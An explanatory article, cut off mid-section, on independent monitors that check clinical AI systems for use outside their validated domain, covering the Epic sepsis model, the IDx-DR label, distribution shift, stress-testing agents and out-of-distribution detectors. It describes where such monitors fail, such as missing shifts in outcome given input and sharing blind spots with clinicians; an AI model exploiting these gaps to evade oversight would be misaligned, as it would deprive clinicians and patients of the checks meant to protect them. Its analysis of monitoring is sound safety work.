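# Independent monitors for clinical AI: detecting use outside the validated domain and deferring to clinicians

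## Why would a clinical AI need a second system to watch it?

An independent monitor for clinical AI is a second system that checks a medical AI's decisions while clinicians are using it. When the AI seems to be working outside the conditions its developers tested, the monitor refers the case to a clinician or restricts what the AI may do. The idea applies both to narrow models, which turn a scan or a patient's vital signs into a score, and to newer systems that run on large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) and may draft advice, order tests or talk with patients. Most published work consists of proposals and of retrospective studies, in which researchers test a monitor on stored records.

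Suppose a hospital uses a program to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The developer tested it on adults, using scanners from two manufacturers, and it missed few bleeds. The hospital then buys a scanner from a third manufacturer, which produces grainier images. The program still produces a probability for every scan, in the same format as before, and the radiologist can't tell from that number that it may be less reliable.

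The bleed detector is the primary system, the clinical AI whose decisions need checking. It can also be called the primary model because it is a single predictive model. Its validated domain is the set of patients, data, equipment, tasks and care settings where testing has shown that it performs acceptably. Scans from the new machine fall outside that domain. Each is an out-of-distribution case, meaning that its data differ from the data the developer used to build and test the model.

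A monitor is a separate system that reviews the primary system's inputs, outputs or actions during use. In this hospital, it might measure the graininess of each incoming scan and, if the value is unusual, withhold the program's answer and send the scan to a radiologist. Passing the decision on a particular case from the AI to a clinician is called deferral. If the monitor flags dozens of scans a day, staff need an alert, called an escalation. They might then run the program in a degraded mode, where it does only part of its job, such as moving urgent-looking scans up the reading list, while radiologists make every diagnosis.

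The scanner example is invented, but monitors for bleed detectors exist. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Stanford that compares the detector's answer with those of five other models and reports how many agree. The Stanford group tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. The method suits black-box systems, where a hospital can see the outputs but not the weights, training data or internal values. Vendors usually sell their tools in this form. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. According to the Stanford group, most of the tools in use lack robust performance monitoring.

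### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Both describe the model from the side of somebody who already has the right answer. A clinician looking at an alert is in the opposite position and wants the positive predictive value: of the patients the model flags, how many have the condition? That depends on how common the condition is:

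PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a bleed detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 emergency scans with 100 bleeds, it flags 90 of the bleeds and 90 of the 900 clean scans, so half of its alerts are right. Among 1,000 outpatient scans with only 10 bleeds, the same detector flags 9 of the bleeds and 99 clean scans, so about one alert in twelve is right.

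If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles everyone's estimated risk. To measure ranking alone, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

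### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known clinical model that did worse in use than expected is Epic Systems' sepsis model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat early and often struggle to recognise. Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. It computed a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

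In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 or more, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, a commentary in the same journal by Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), gives the sensitivity as 33%, the specificity as 83% and the positive predictive value as 12%. The model flagged only 183 of the sepsis patients (7%) whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in good time, and for the rest it either raised no alert or added little.

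Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap partly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on such data learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already spotted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of what counts as sepsis and when it begins. If that is right, the model was used outside its validated domain even without a new scanner or new kind of patient, because hospitals wanted early warning and Epic had not tested for that.

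These figures describe the original version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression and can be tuned on each hospital's own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each had tuned the new version locally and kept the old one running in shadow mode, on live data but without letting its scores affect care. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly double the old version's. By Epic's count, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

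The product has improved, but there is still a case for monitoring it. The threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from a neighbouring hospital could perform very differently. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The developer also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this rule left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before onset. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted the antibiotic and culture orders used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The study was also not designed to show whether patients did better.

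### Can clinicians catch the errors themselves?

The usual safeguard is for clinicians to review AI outputs before acting on them, as the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), who describe these recommendations in *Clinician in the loop*, consider this a poor safeguard. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe, and suggest ways of designing systems to support it.

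Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, especially under time pressure or a heavy workload. It has some experimental support in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports a randomised study in which clinicians judged written cases with help from a systematically biased model. Their diagnostic accuracy fell, and showing them explanations of the model's output did not fully restore it.

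A model that is rarely wrong is harder to supervise in one respect. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a "vigilance decrement" in which people checking such a system grow less watchful and miss the few errors that do occur. If a detector is wrong once in 500 scans, a radiologist who checks every answer faithfully will agree with it 499 times for each error caught.

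Checking also takes time that clinicians do not have. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins calls the load that assistive AI places on physicians "almost superhuman" (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rx*, 2025). The load is heaviest with systems that write text. Clinicians can eventually compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but a paragraph of advice has no single correct version, so somebody has to read it against the patient's record. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), clinicians cannot do this as fast as the systems produce text. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, add that a scheme that assumes a reviewer is always available was never realistic in many poorer countries, where one clinician may care for an enormous number of patients.

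Overruling the AI can also burden both clinician and patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI marks it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist follows the AI, the patient undergoes a biopsy that is probably unnecessary. Overruling it means extra documentation, a worried patient, and legal liability if the AI turns out to be right.

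Clinicians can wrongly reject an AI's advice as well as wrongly accept it. Much of this literature is commentary, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 101 American physicians wrote management plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. AI assistance improved the plans, but the physicians often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them, and they scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Clinician review adds inconsistency as well as judgement, so it should not be expected to catch errors at a fixed rate.

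### The case against a second AI, and the reply

If people cannot keep up, software might sort the work for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade the output of other language models, suggests that the most feasible early use is triage, in which the judge picks out doubtful documents for a clinician to read. This is attractive because the judge is fast. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Authority*, an AI judge took 22 seconds to score each summary of a patient's record, compared with around 10 minutes for physicians, and its scores agreed closely with theirs.

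Critics object that a monitor is one more fallible component that needs its own validation and upkeep. It also produces false alarms, which are warnings on cases that the primary system handled correctly. Because a good primary system rarely makes errors, even an accurate monitor can have a low positive predictive value. If the primary system is wrong in one case in a hundred and the monitor has 90% sensitivity and specificity, eleven in twelve warnings are false. Fang and colleagues had this problem with their own monitor. Its warnings improved overall accuracy when the detector reported a bleed, regardless of how common bleeds were, but when the detector reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gain.

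False reassurance from a monitor is harder to measure. A radiologist who expects the monitor to flag problems may take the absence of an alert as confirmation of the AI's output. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which generally favours the method, lists automation bias and correlated errors among the risks of having one AI evaluate another.

A monitor can be useful without being better than a clinician, or even very good, if it catches some errors that people miss and doesn't raise too many false alarms. Its value depends on how many of the same errors both miss. Suppose that clinicians miss 30 of every 100 errors and the monitor misses 40. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 12 errors get past both. If the monitor misses all 30 of the errors that clinicians miss, then all 30 get past, and the monitor adds nothing but false alarms.

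The limited evidence on the overlap is mixed. The Stanford monitor tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that mimic bleeding, which radiologists also find hard. With text, the problem is omissions. Wu and colleagues tested language models and medical AI tools on the same kind of consultation and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Yet *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that AI judges of eight different designs did barely better than guessing at telling a complete clinical note from a copy that lacked one fact, though they were good at spotting insertions and changes. A fact missing from a note is not quite the same as a missing recommendation, but the two are similar enough to be a concern. However, Wu and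 colleagues also found that teams of AI agents gave safer advice than single general-purpose models did. The reply therefore looks sound for invented or distorted content, but unproven for the omissions that seem to matter most.

### What a monitor can check

Monitors differ in what they examine, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that another does. Some examine a single case, such as the grainy scan, to judge whether the primary system's answer for that scan or patient deserves trust. They must do this within seconds or minutes, before anyone can confirm the diagnosis, and the natural response to a warning is to defer to a clinician.

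Other monitors examine performance over many cases. It took thousands of records to show that the Epic sepsis model was missing two cases in three, which no individual alert could have revealed. These monitors look for drift, a change in the data or a loss of performance that develops over time, and the usual response is to escalate the problem to whoever is responsible for the system. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives distribution shift as a possible cause, because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, but notes that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched. A count of alerts alone could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

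A monitor can also check a proposed action. This matters for AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal and may use other software to do so, for example to change a prescription in the health record. Even if the patient is typical and the agent's average record is excellent, a particular order may be dangerous because of a kidney result from that morning. The monitor has to check the order before it takes effect. A monitor that is built on language models and oversees another AI agent is called a supervisory agent. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents and concluded that such systems need limits on their actions, ways to recover from errors, and human oversight. Most of the evidence they found came from public benchmarks, simulations, stored data and small panels of experts, so it doesn't show how often a supervisory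 agent on a working ward would stop a harmful order or delay a good one.

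## What is a model's validated domain, and how much of it can software check?

A monitor can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down, and for a regulated device most of those are on its label. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is a good example because its limits are specific. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. After the trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the FDA authorised it in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI to work autonomously, without a doctor reading the images.

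### What one device's label contains

Digital Diagnostics' US *Indications for Use* limits the device to people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. It excludes patients who are pregnant, who report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss, or who have had retinal surgery, retinal laser treatment or injections into the eye. Staff must take the photographs with a Topcon NW400 camera. The images must be in colour and in focus, and must show the fovea (the point of sharpest vision) and the disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics reproduces, adds a minimum size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and requires two images of each eye.

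The evidence for these limits comes from a prospective trial of 900 people at ten American primary care sites. Of these, 819 had usable results from both the device and expert graders. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The staff who took the photographs had never imaged eyes and received four hours of training. In a smaller test, three operators using two cameras of the same model photographed each of 24 patients ten times, and the device gave the same result every time for 23 of them.

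A patient can meet every condition on the label and still belong to a group that the developer barely tested. The label covers all adults with diabetes, but only 7.1% of the trial's participants had type 1 diabetes and only 1.6% were Asian. The FDA summary reports no significant effect of race on sensitivity. However, the trial included only about 14 Asian participants, of whom perhaps three or four had the disease, so it could hardly have detected a difference in sensitivity for that group.

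*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a hospital uses the device more widely. This prospective German study included 875 hospital inpatients aged 8 to 92, half of whom had type 1 diabetes, and excluded only patients who declined to take part. Staff photographed some of them with a Zeiss camera. The American label doesn't apply in Germany, but Digital Diagnostics' European *Indications for Use* also specifies adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Only 63.4% of the patients got a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

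Part of that gap comes from the procedure. The American operators could retake photographs, and they used eye drops to widen the pupils of nearly a quarter of the participants, while the German protocol allowed neither. When a medical student began taking the photographs, the software could not analyse 46.9% of them on the first day, but it rejected none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the share it could not analyse rose to 18.8%. The operator's skill is therefore part of the validated domain, but image files have no field for it.

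A change of camera can require a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how Digital Diagnostics adapted the system for a cheaper handheld camera and tested it again at eight primary care sites. The handheld camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast, and covers less of the retina.

### Model facts labels and the operational design domain

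Device labels are long documents written for regulators and buyers, whereas a model facts label is a short standard summary for the people who use a model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, installed at six hospitals, in which every model must have a model facts label before it can reach clinical display. The label lists the model's intended use, eligible population, overall and subgroup performance, calibration, known failure modes and the date of its last revalidation. A separate file holds the eligibility rules, such as the type of image the model needs, in a form that software can apply.

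At the Montreal Heart Institute, the platform handled 607 jobs over about six weeks in 2026 for models that read coronary angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries). It stopped 92 before the model ran, all because the study contained no angiogram of the right type. This shows that a simple rule can catch a lot of unsuitable input, though the operating records come from one hospital and were published by the platform's own developers.

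They also show the limits of such rules. One of the models estimates how well the heart pumps, and it did worse when the artery responsible for the patient's heart attack was the right coronary. Those patients have valid angiograms, so a rule about image type doesn't exclude them. The label can also be wrong. When the developers audited their registry, they found that one model's facts file listed the wrong type of image.

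Engineers of automated vehicles use a stricter version of the same idea, called the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a level 3 system drives by itself while a person stands ready to take over. It must recognise when it is about to leave its domain and alert that person in good time. Applying this to medicine would mean choosing limits that software can check during use and deciding in advance what happens when a case crosses one.

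The LumineticsCore label requires an immediate retest or a referral for patients whose images the software can't analyse. It relies on staff to notice most of its other exclusions. This is partly unavoidable, because a retinal camera can't detect some of them, such as pregnancy.

### Turning the label into a checklist

The table sorts the main conditions on the LumineticsCore label by how far software could check them.

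| Condition | Where software could look | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or older | Date of birth | Images filed under the wrong patient |
| Topcon NW400 camera | Camera name in the image file | Files that lost this information when staff exported them |
| Colour, size, focus, two views of each eye | The images themselves | Borderline quality |
| Diagnosed diabetes | Diagnosis codes, blood tests | Diagnoses made elsewhere |
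| No earlier retinopathy, eye injections, or retinal laser treatment or surgery | Diagnosis and procedure codes, clinic letters | Treatment at another hospital |
| Not pregnant | Recent tests, maternity records | Early or unrecorded pregnancy |
| No blurred vision, floaters or vision loss | An answer that staff have recorded | Everything, if nobody asks |

Software can check the first three rows well, and IDx-DR already checks image quality. It rejected the images of about 4% of patients in the American trial, 26% in the German study, and 15% of the 1,350 patients in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*. Each rejection creates work, but it keeps IDx-DR from giving a confident answer based on a doubtful image.

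The middle rows depend on the record. If the field for laser treatment is empty, the patient may never have had any, or nobody may have asked. It is safer for a monitor to treat an empty field as unknown and request the answer than to read it as "no". In the German study, 101 patients had documented laser treatment in the right eye, and staff still obtained images from about two-thirds of them and sent these to the software. The protocol allowed this, but it means a good photograph of an ineligible patient can evidently reach the software. Software could learn to recognise the traces that some history leaves, such as laser scars on the retina, but a patient's account of blurred vision leaves no trace.

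Other conditions that affect performance don't appear on the label. Local optometrists might start screening the patients at highest risk, so that primary care practices photograph mostly healthy eyes. A hospital might change how it treats a disease, so that the same test result is followed by a different outcome. No field in any one patient's record would show either change.

### Three types of shift

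A hospital can differ from the place where developers tested a model in which inputs turn up and how often, P(X); in how common the disease is, P(Y); and in how likely the disease is given a particular input, P(Y|X). Here X is the input, such as a retinal photograph, and Y is the truth about the patient, such as whether retinopathy is present.

In the first type of shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The grainy scanner from the previous section could be an example, as could a clinic with older patients and more cataracts. Because the inputs look different, a monitor can measure the difference and turn it into a score for each case.

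In the second type, P(Y) changes. The disease becomes rarer or more common, but diseased eyes and healthy eyes each look as they did before. The positive predictive value changes too, as it did for the bleed detector in the previous section. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, it is about 69% among 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence (180 correct flags and 80 false ones) and about 16% among 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence (18 correct and 98 false).

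No photograph in the second group looks unusual, so a monitor that checks them one at a time would raise no alert. Counting the patients flagged would reveal a change, because their share falls from 26% to 11.6%. But the share would fall by the same amount if prevalence had stayed at 20% and the detector's sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 18%. A hospital couldn't tell from the count alone whether fewer patients had the condition or the detector was missing more cases.

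Prevalence has a large effect on the positive predictive value of real products. The IDx-DR trial deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes, and about 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. The device's positive predictive value was 72.7%. A Dutch guideline, Richtlijnendatabase's *Diabetische retinopathie*, contrasts the trial population with an ordinary screening population in which 7.2% of patients needed referral, a figure that includes 2.4% whose images could not be graded. At 7.2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 39%. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of an authorised detector of blood clots in the lung with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a prevalence of 3%, 63% of its flags are false.

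Hospitals can prepare for this before they start using a model. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends testing on local data and looking at predictive values for the local prevalence rather than at overall accuracy or AUROC. Those predictive values apply only while the prevalence stays the same.

In the third type of shift, P(Y|X) changes even though the inputs and their frequencies stay the same. Imagine a model that predicts from vital signs which patients will deteriorate. Of every 100 patients with a certain pattern, 40 used to do so. The hospital then begins treating that pattern at once, and the number falls to 15. The vital signs that the model reads are the same as ever, but its 40% is now far too high. (A change in prevalence alters P(Y|X) as well, as the falling predictive value shows.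 The difference is that here the inputs need not change at all, even in aggregate.)

Inputs alone cannot reveal this. The joint distribution of inputs and truths factors into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

A monitor without access to outcomes receives samples only from P(X). If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed, anything the monitor computes from the inputs will have the same distribution before and after the change. That includes average brightness, distance from the training images, the primary model's score and the scores of any other model that uses the same inputs. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks when nothing has changed will therefore also raise an alarm in only 5% of weeks after P(Y|X) changes. More data or a better algorithm won't help unless the monitor also has some information about Y, such as diagnoses, follow-up results or corrections by clinicians.

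A Dutch evaluation of IDx-DR nearly isolates this effect. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that three retinal specialists graded photographs from a diabetes care programme under two sets of criteria. The device's sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral was 91% under one and 68% under the other. Only the definition of disease differed, since both comparisons used the same photographs and the same software answers. A similar problem arose with the Epic sepsis model when hospitals used a different definition of sepsis from the vendor's.

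The argument depends on P(X) staying exactly the same, which it often doesn't in practice. A new treatment policy may coincide with new patients or new equipment, which a monitor may detect. Its warning would then be justified, but would not show whether the model's predictions were still accurate.

### Finding the edges by stress testing

A label records chosen limits, and a model's accuracy may drop well before a case reaches them. To find where it drops, developers can take images with known diagnoses, alter one property, such as brightness or blur, in steps, and measure accuracy at each step. The model's limit for that property is the point where accuracy falls below an acceptable level. For IDx-DR, that level might be the 85% sensitivity threshold its trial had to meet. A monitor could then measure the same property in live images.

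Somebody has to guess which properties will vary, and a language model can help. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that tests image classifiers before deployment. The user supplies a trained model and some representative images, and answers questions about where the model will run. Two sub-agents, one proposing and one criticising, then choose the accuracy measures and which of 22 simulated changes to apply. The software runs the tests, by default on a tenth of the images, and the agent writes a report with suggestions for retraining. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar.

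Kuhn and Buettner first tried it on a prize-level melanoma classifier. They told the agent that the classifier would run on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. It also worked best on centred, slightly enlarged lesions and was overconfident. On a separate set of photographs with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, its AUROC fell by more than 15%. This fits the audit's findings, but the photographs differed in several ways at once, so the test can't show how much of the drop was due to lighting.

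The written report also needs checking. It warned that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. But at a sensitivity of 0.47, the classifier would miss more than half, and even at 0.59 it was missing about two in five.

The main experiment was retrospective. The researchers trained four types of neural network on three kinds of image and tested them on images from other hospitals or clinics. They compared networks trained without altered images, networks trained with AutoAugment (a general-purpose recipe for altering training images) and networks trained with ModelAuditor's tailored suggestions. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the results on the unfamiliar images were:

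| Images and measure | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue, balanced accuracy | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The advantage over AutoAugment was clear on skin lesions, where three of the four networks did worse with AutoAugment than with no alterations. On chest X-rays, the advantage was less than one percentage point of AUROC for every network. On tissue images, it almost disappeared for VGG-19, another of the four.

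These results support using ModelAuditor to improve training more strongly than they support using it to map a validated domain. The experiment tested whether its suggestions improved a retrained model, but not how closely the simulated performance drops matched those at a new hospital, which someone setting limits for a monitor would need to know. The simulations also alter the image while keeping the original diagnosis, so they cover changes in P(X) but not in prevalence or P(Y|X). Kuhn and Buettner note that no catalogue of simulated changes can be exhaustive and that models still need continuous monitoring in use.

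### When the model can talk about anything

LumineticsCore performs one task on four photographs and returns one of three outputs: disease detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. A conversational agent's inputs and outputs have no such limits. A patient may start by asking about a repeat prescription and mention chest pain three messages later. The significance of "I feel dizzy" depends on whether the patient is a healthy 25-year-old or someone who recently started a blood pressure drug. A list of approved topics would either exclude much of what patients bring up or be too long to test. There is also often no single correct reply, so a developer must define what counts as an error before measuring the agent's error rate.

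Systems that read images and write text fall in between. Kadoury and colleagues have connected MedGemma 1.5, an open model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, to their platform, though they don't claim that it is ready for clinical use. Software can verify that the input is a chest X-ray, but it has no comparably simple rule for checking whether the draft includes only findings the model has been tested on.

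An alternative to listing inputs is to limit what the agent may do, as Fan and colleagues recommend. A clinic could let an agent take a history and prepare repeat prescriptions for certain drugs, but not start a drug or change a dose. Software can check a prescription against these limits whatever the conversation was about. The clinic could also name events that always require the agent to stop, such as chest pain or a possible pregnancy, but the monitor would then have to recognise them in the patient's own words. Neither measure covers bad advice that doesn't lead to an order.

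For an agent that gives advice, a developer can define the domain by example, testing the agent on a large sample of real requests and treating similar requests as covered. Wu and colleagues' cases, which came from doctors seeking specialist advice, could serve as this sample. But it is hard to decide which requests are similar enough. A doctor's request usually includes the relevant history, while a patient with the same illness may leave out the detail that changes the answer.

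## How can a monitor recognise a single case the model was not validated for?

The camera name in an image file can reveal untested equipment, but no field records that a scan shows a disease the developer never included. To catch such a case, a monitor has to analyse the scan itself. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each case looks compared with the data used to develop the primary model, and flags the case when the score crosses a threshold. Because the detector does not use the diagnosis, it will miss a change in prevalence or in what the same inputs mean for the patient.

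Some outliers are much easier to catch than others. *CLASP* (2026), which proposes a detector based on medical image-and-text models, uses a chest X-ray test with outliers that range from obvious to near. The familiar images show normal chests or pneumonia. The obvious outliers are photographs of everyday objects, and the near outliers are chest X-rays with other findings. The test also includes children's chest X-rays, a familiar type of image from an unfamiliar group of patients. In a hospital, a knee X-ray filed as a chest X-ray would be an obvious outlier, and a good chest X-ray showing a rare lung disease would be a near one.

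### Input rules and output scores

An input rule compares fields in the file, or simple measurements of the image, with a list of permitted values. It needs only the input, so it works with a black-box system, and staff can see why it stopped a case. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival from CT scans, builds its outliers from differences in exposure time and X-ray tube current. A rule could check both settings, since scanners normally write them into the file. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers eye clinics, where external-eye photographs and chest X-rays can get mixed in with the retinal images. Simple methods might be enough to keep these out, because medical images vary so little in viewpoint and lighting.

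Rules miss any change that nobody wrote a rule for. For instance, doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole, and image files have no metadata field that records the ink. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that such marks can make a skin cancer classifier considerably less accurate.

The next simplest option is to use the primary model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z_c, called a logit, for each class c, and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function:

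p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities the model assigns to the possible classes. A monitor flags a case when this value is low, on the assumption that it will be lower for unfamiliar cases. The monitor needs only the model's output probabilities, which some products display.

The assumption that a model will be less confident on unfamiliar cases is often false. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names the surgical instrument in a video frame. When the model answered "grasper" on the kind of gallbladder surgery it was trained on, it gave that answer an average probability of 79%. On frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data, the average for the same answer was 94%. The model rated the unfamiliar instruments as more like graspers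 than like any other instrument it was trained to name.

The energy score uses the logits before the softmax step:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar case. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 6, about 88% and 12%, but the energies are −2.1 and −8.1. The energy score keeps the overall strength of the model's response, which softmax discards. This helps if unfamiliar images produce weak responses. The score requires the logits, which vendors seldom provide. Like the maximum probability, it can also miss an unfamiliar case when the model is confident, since a model that confidently mistakes a new instrument for a grasper may well produce a large logit for grasper. On the pig surgery, the output-based scores had an average AUROC of 0.34, so they usually indicated that it was more familiar than the surgery the model was trained on.

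### Distances in feature space

Just before its final step, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features. A monitor can check whether a new image's features lie close to those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

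Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary around those averages. The minimum corresponds to the nearest class.

Suppose that a bleed detector had only two features and that clean scans were the nearest class. Both features average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, so a scan that is high on one is usually high on the other. For a scan with feature values a and b, the formula becomes:

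D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

Scan A has features (2, 2), so its D² is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. Scan B has features (2, −2), so its D² is 14.4 / 0.36, or 40. Both scans are the same straight-line distance from the average, 2.8 units, but only B breaks the usual pattern. To set a threshold, the hospital scores 1,000 scans from the validated domain that were not used in training and finds the value that only 50 of them exceed. If this value is 6.0, the monitor accepts scan A and defers scan B to a radiologist. It will also flag about 5% of scans from the validated domain, which is about ten a day in a hospital that performs 200 of them daily.

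This method needs the model's internal features and a summary of its training data, and a hospital cannot access either in a black-box system. The hospital could compute features with a separate open network, but those features might miss the input differences that cause errors in the vendor's model.

The method barely responds to something new in an image if it moves the image's features in a direction in which the training images already vary a lot, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ discounts deviations in that direction. This is also why scan A scored so low. Anthony and colleagues think this explains why, for a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like anything in the training images. They tested 40 detectors, and most did worse when the colour of an ink mark or colour chart differed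 from that of the lesions. On the real images, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC, compared with 1.5 for output-based methods.

A controlled experiment on chest X-rays supports the idea that the detector is more sensitive to the features the model relies on. Anthony and colleagues trained models to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and then pasted small squares onto new images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in all the training images and trained new models, it detected dark squares better. On skin images, removing the few feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap in detection between marks of different colours, but finding those directions required examples of the marks.

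A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new image's features to those of the kth closest training image, where k might be 50. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that each class forms a single oval cloud. However, it requires the stored features of individual training patients, which a vendor may be unwilling to share, and it can't detect a difference that the features don't capture. It can also flag legitimate patients from a small group because the training set contained few like them.

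### Conformal p-values

A distance of 4.4 means little to a radiologist. A conformal p-value converts any of these scores into the share of familiar cases that look at least as unusual. With n held-out cases from the validated domain, it is:

p = (1 + number of held-out cases with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

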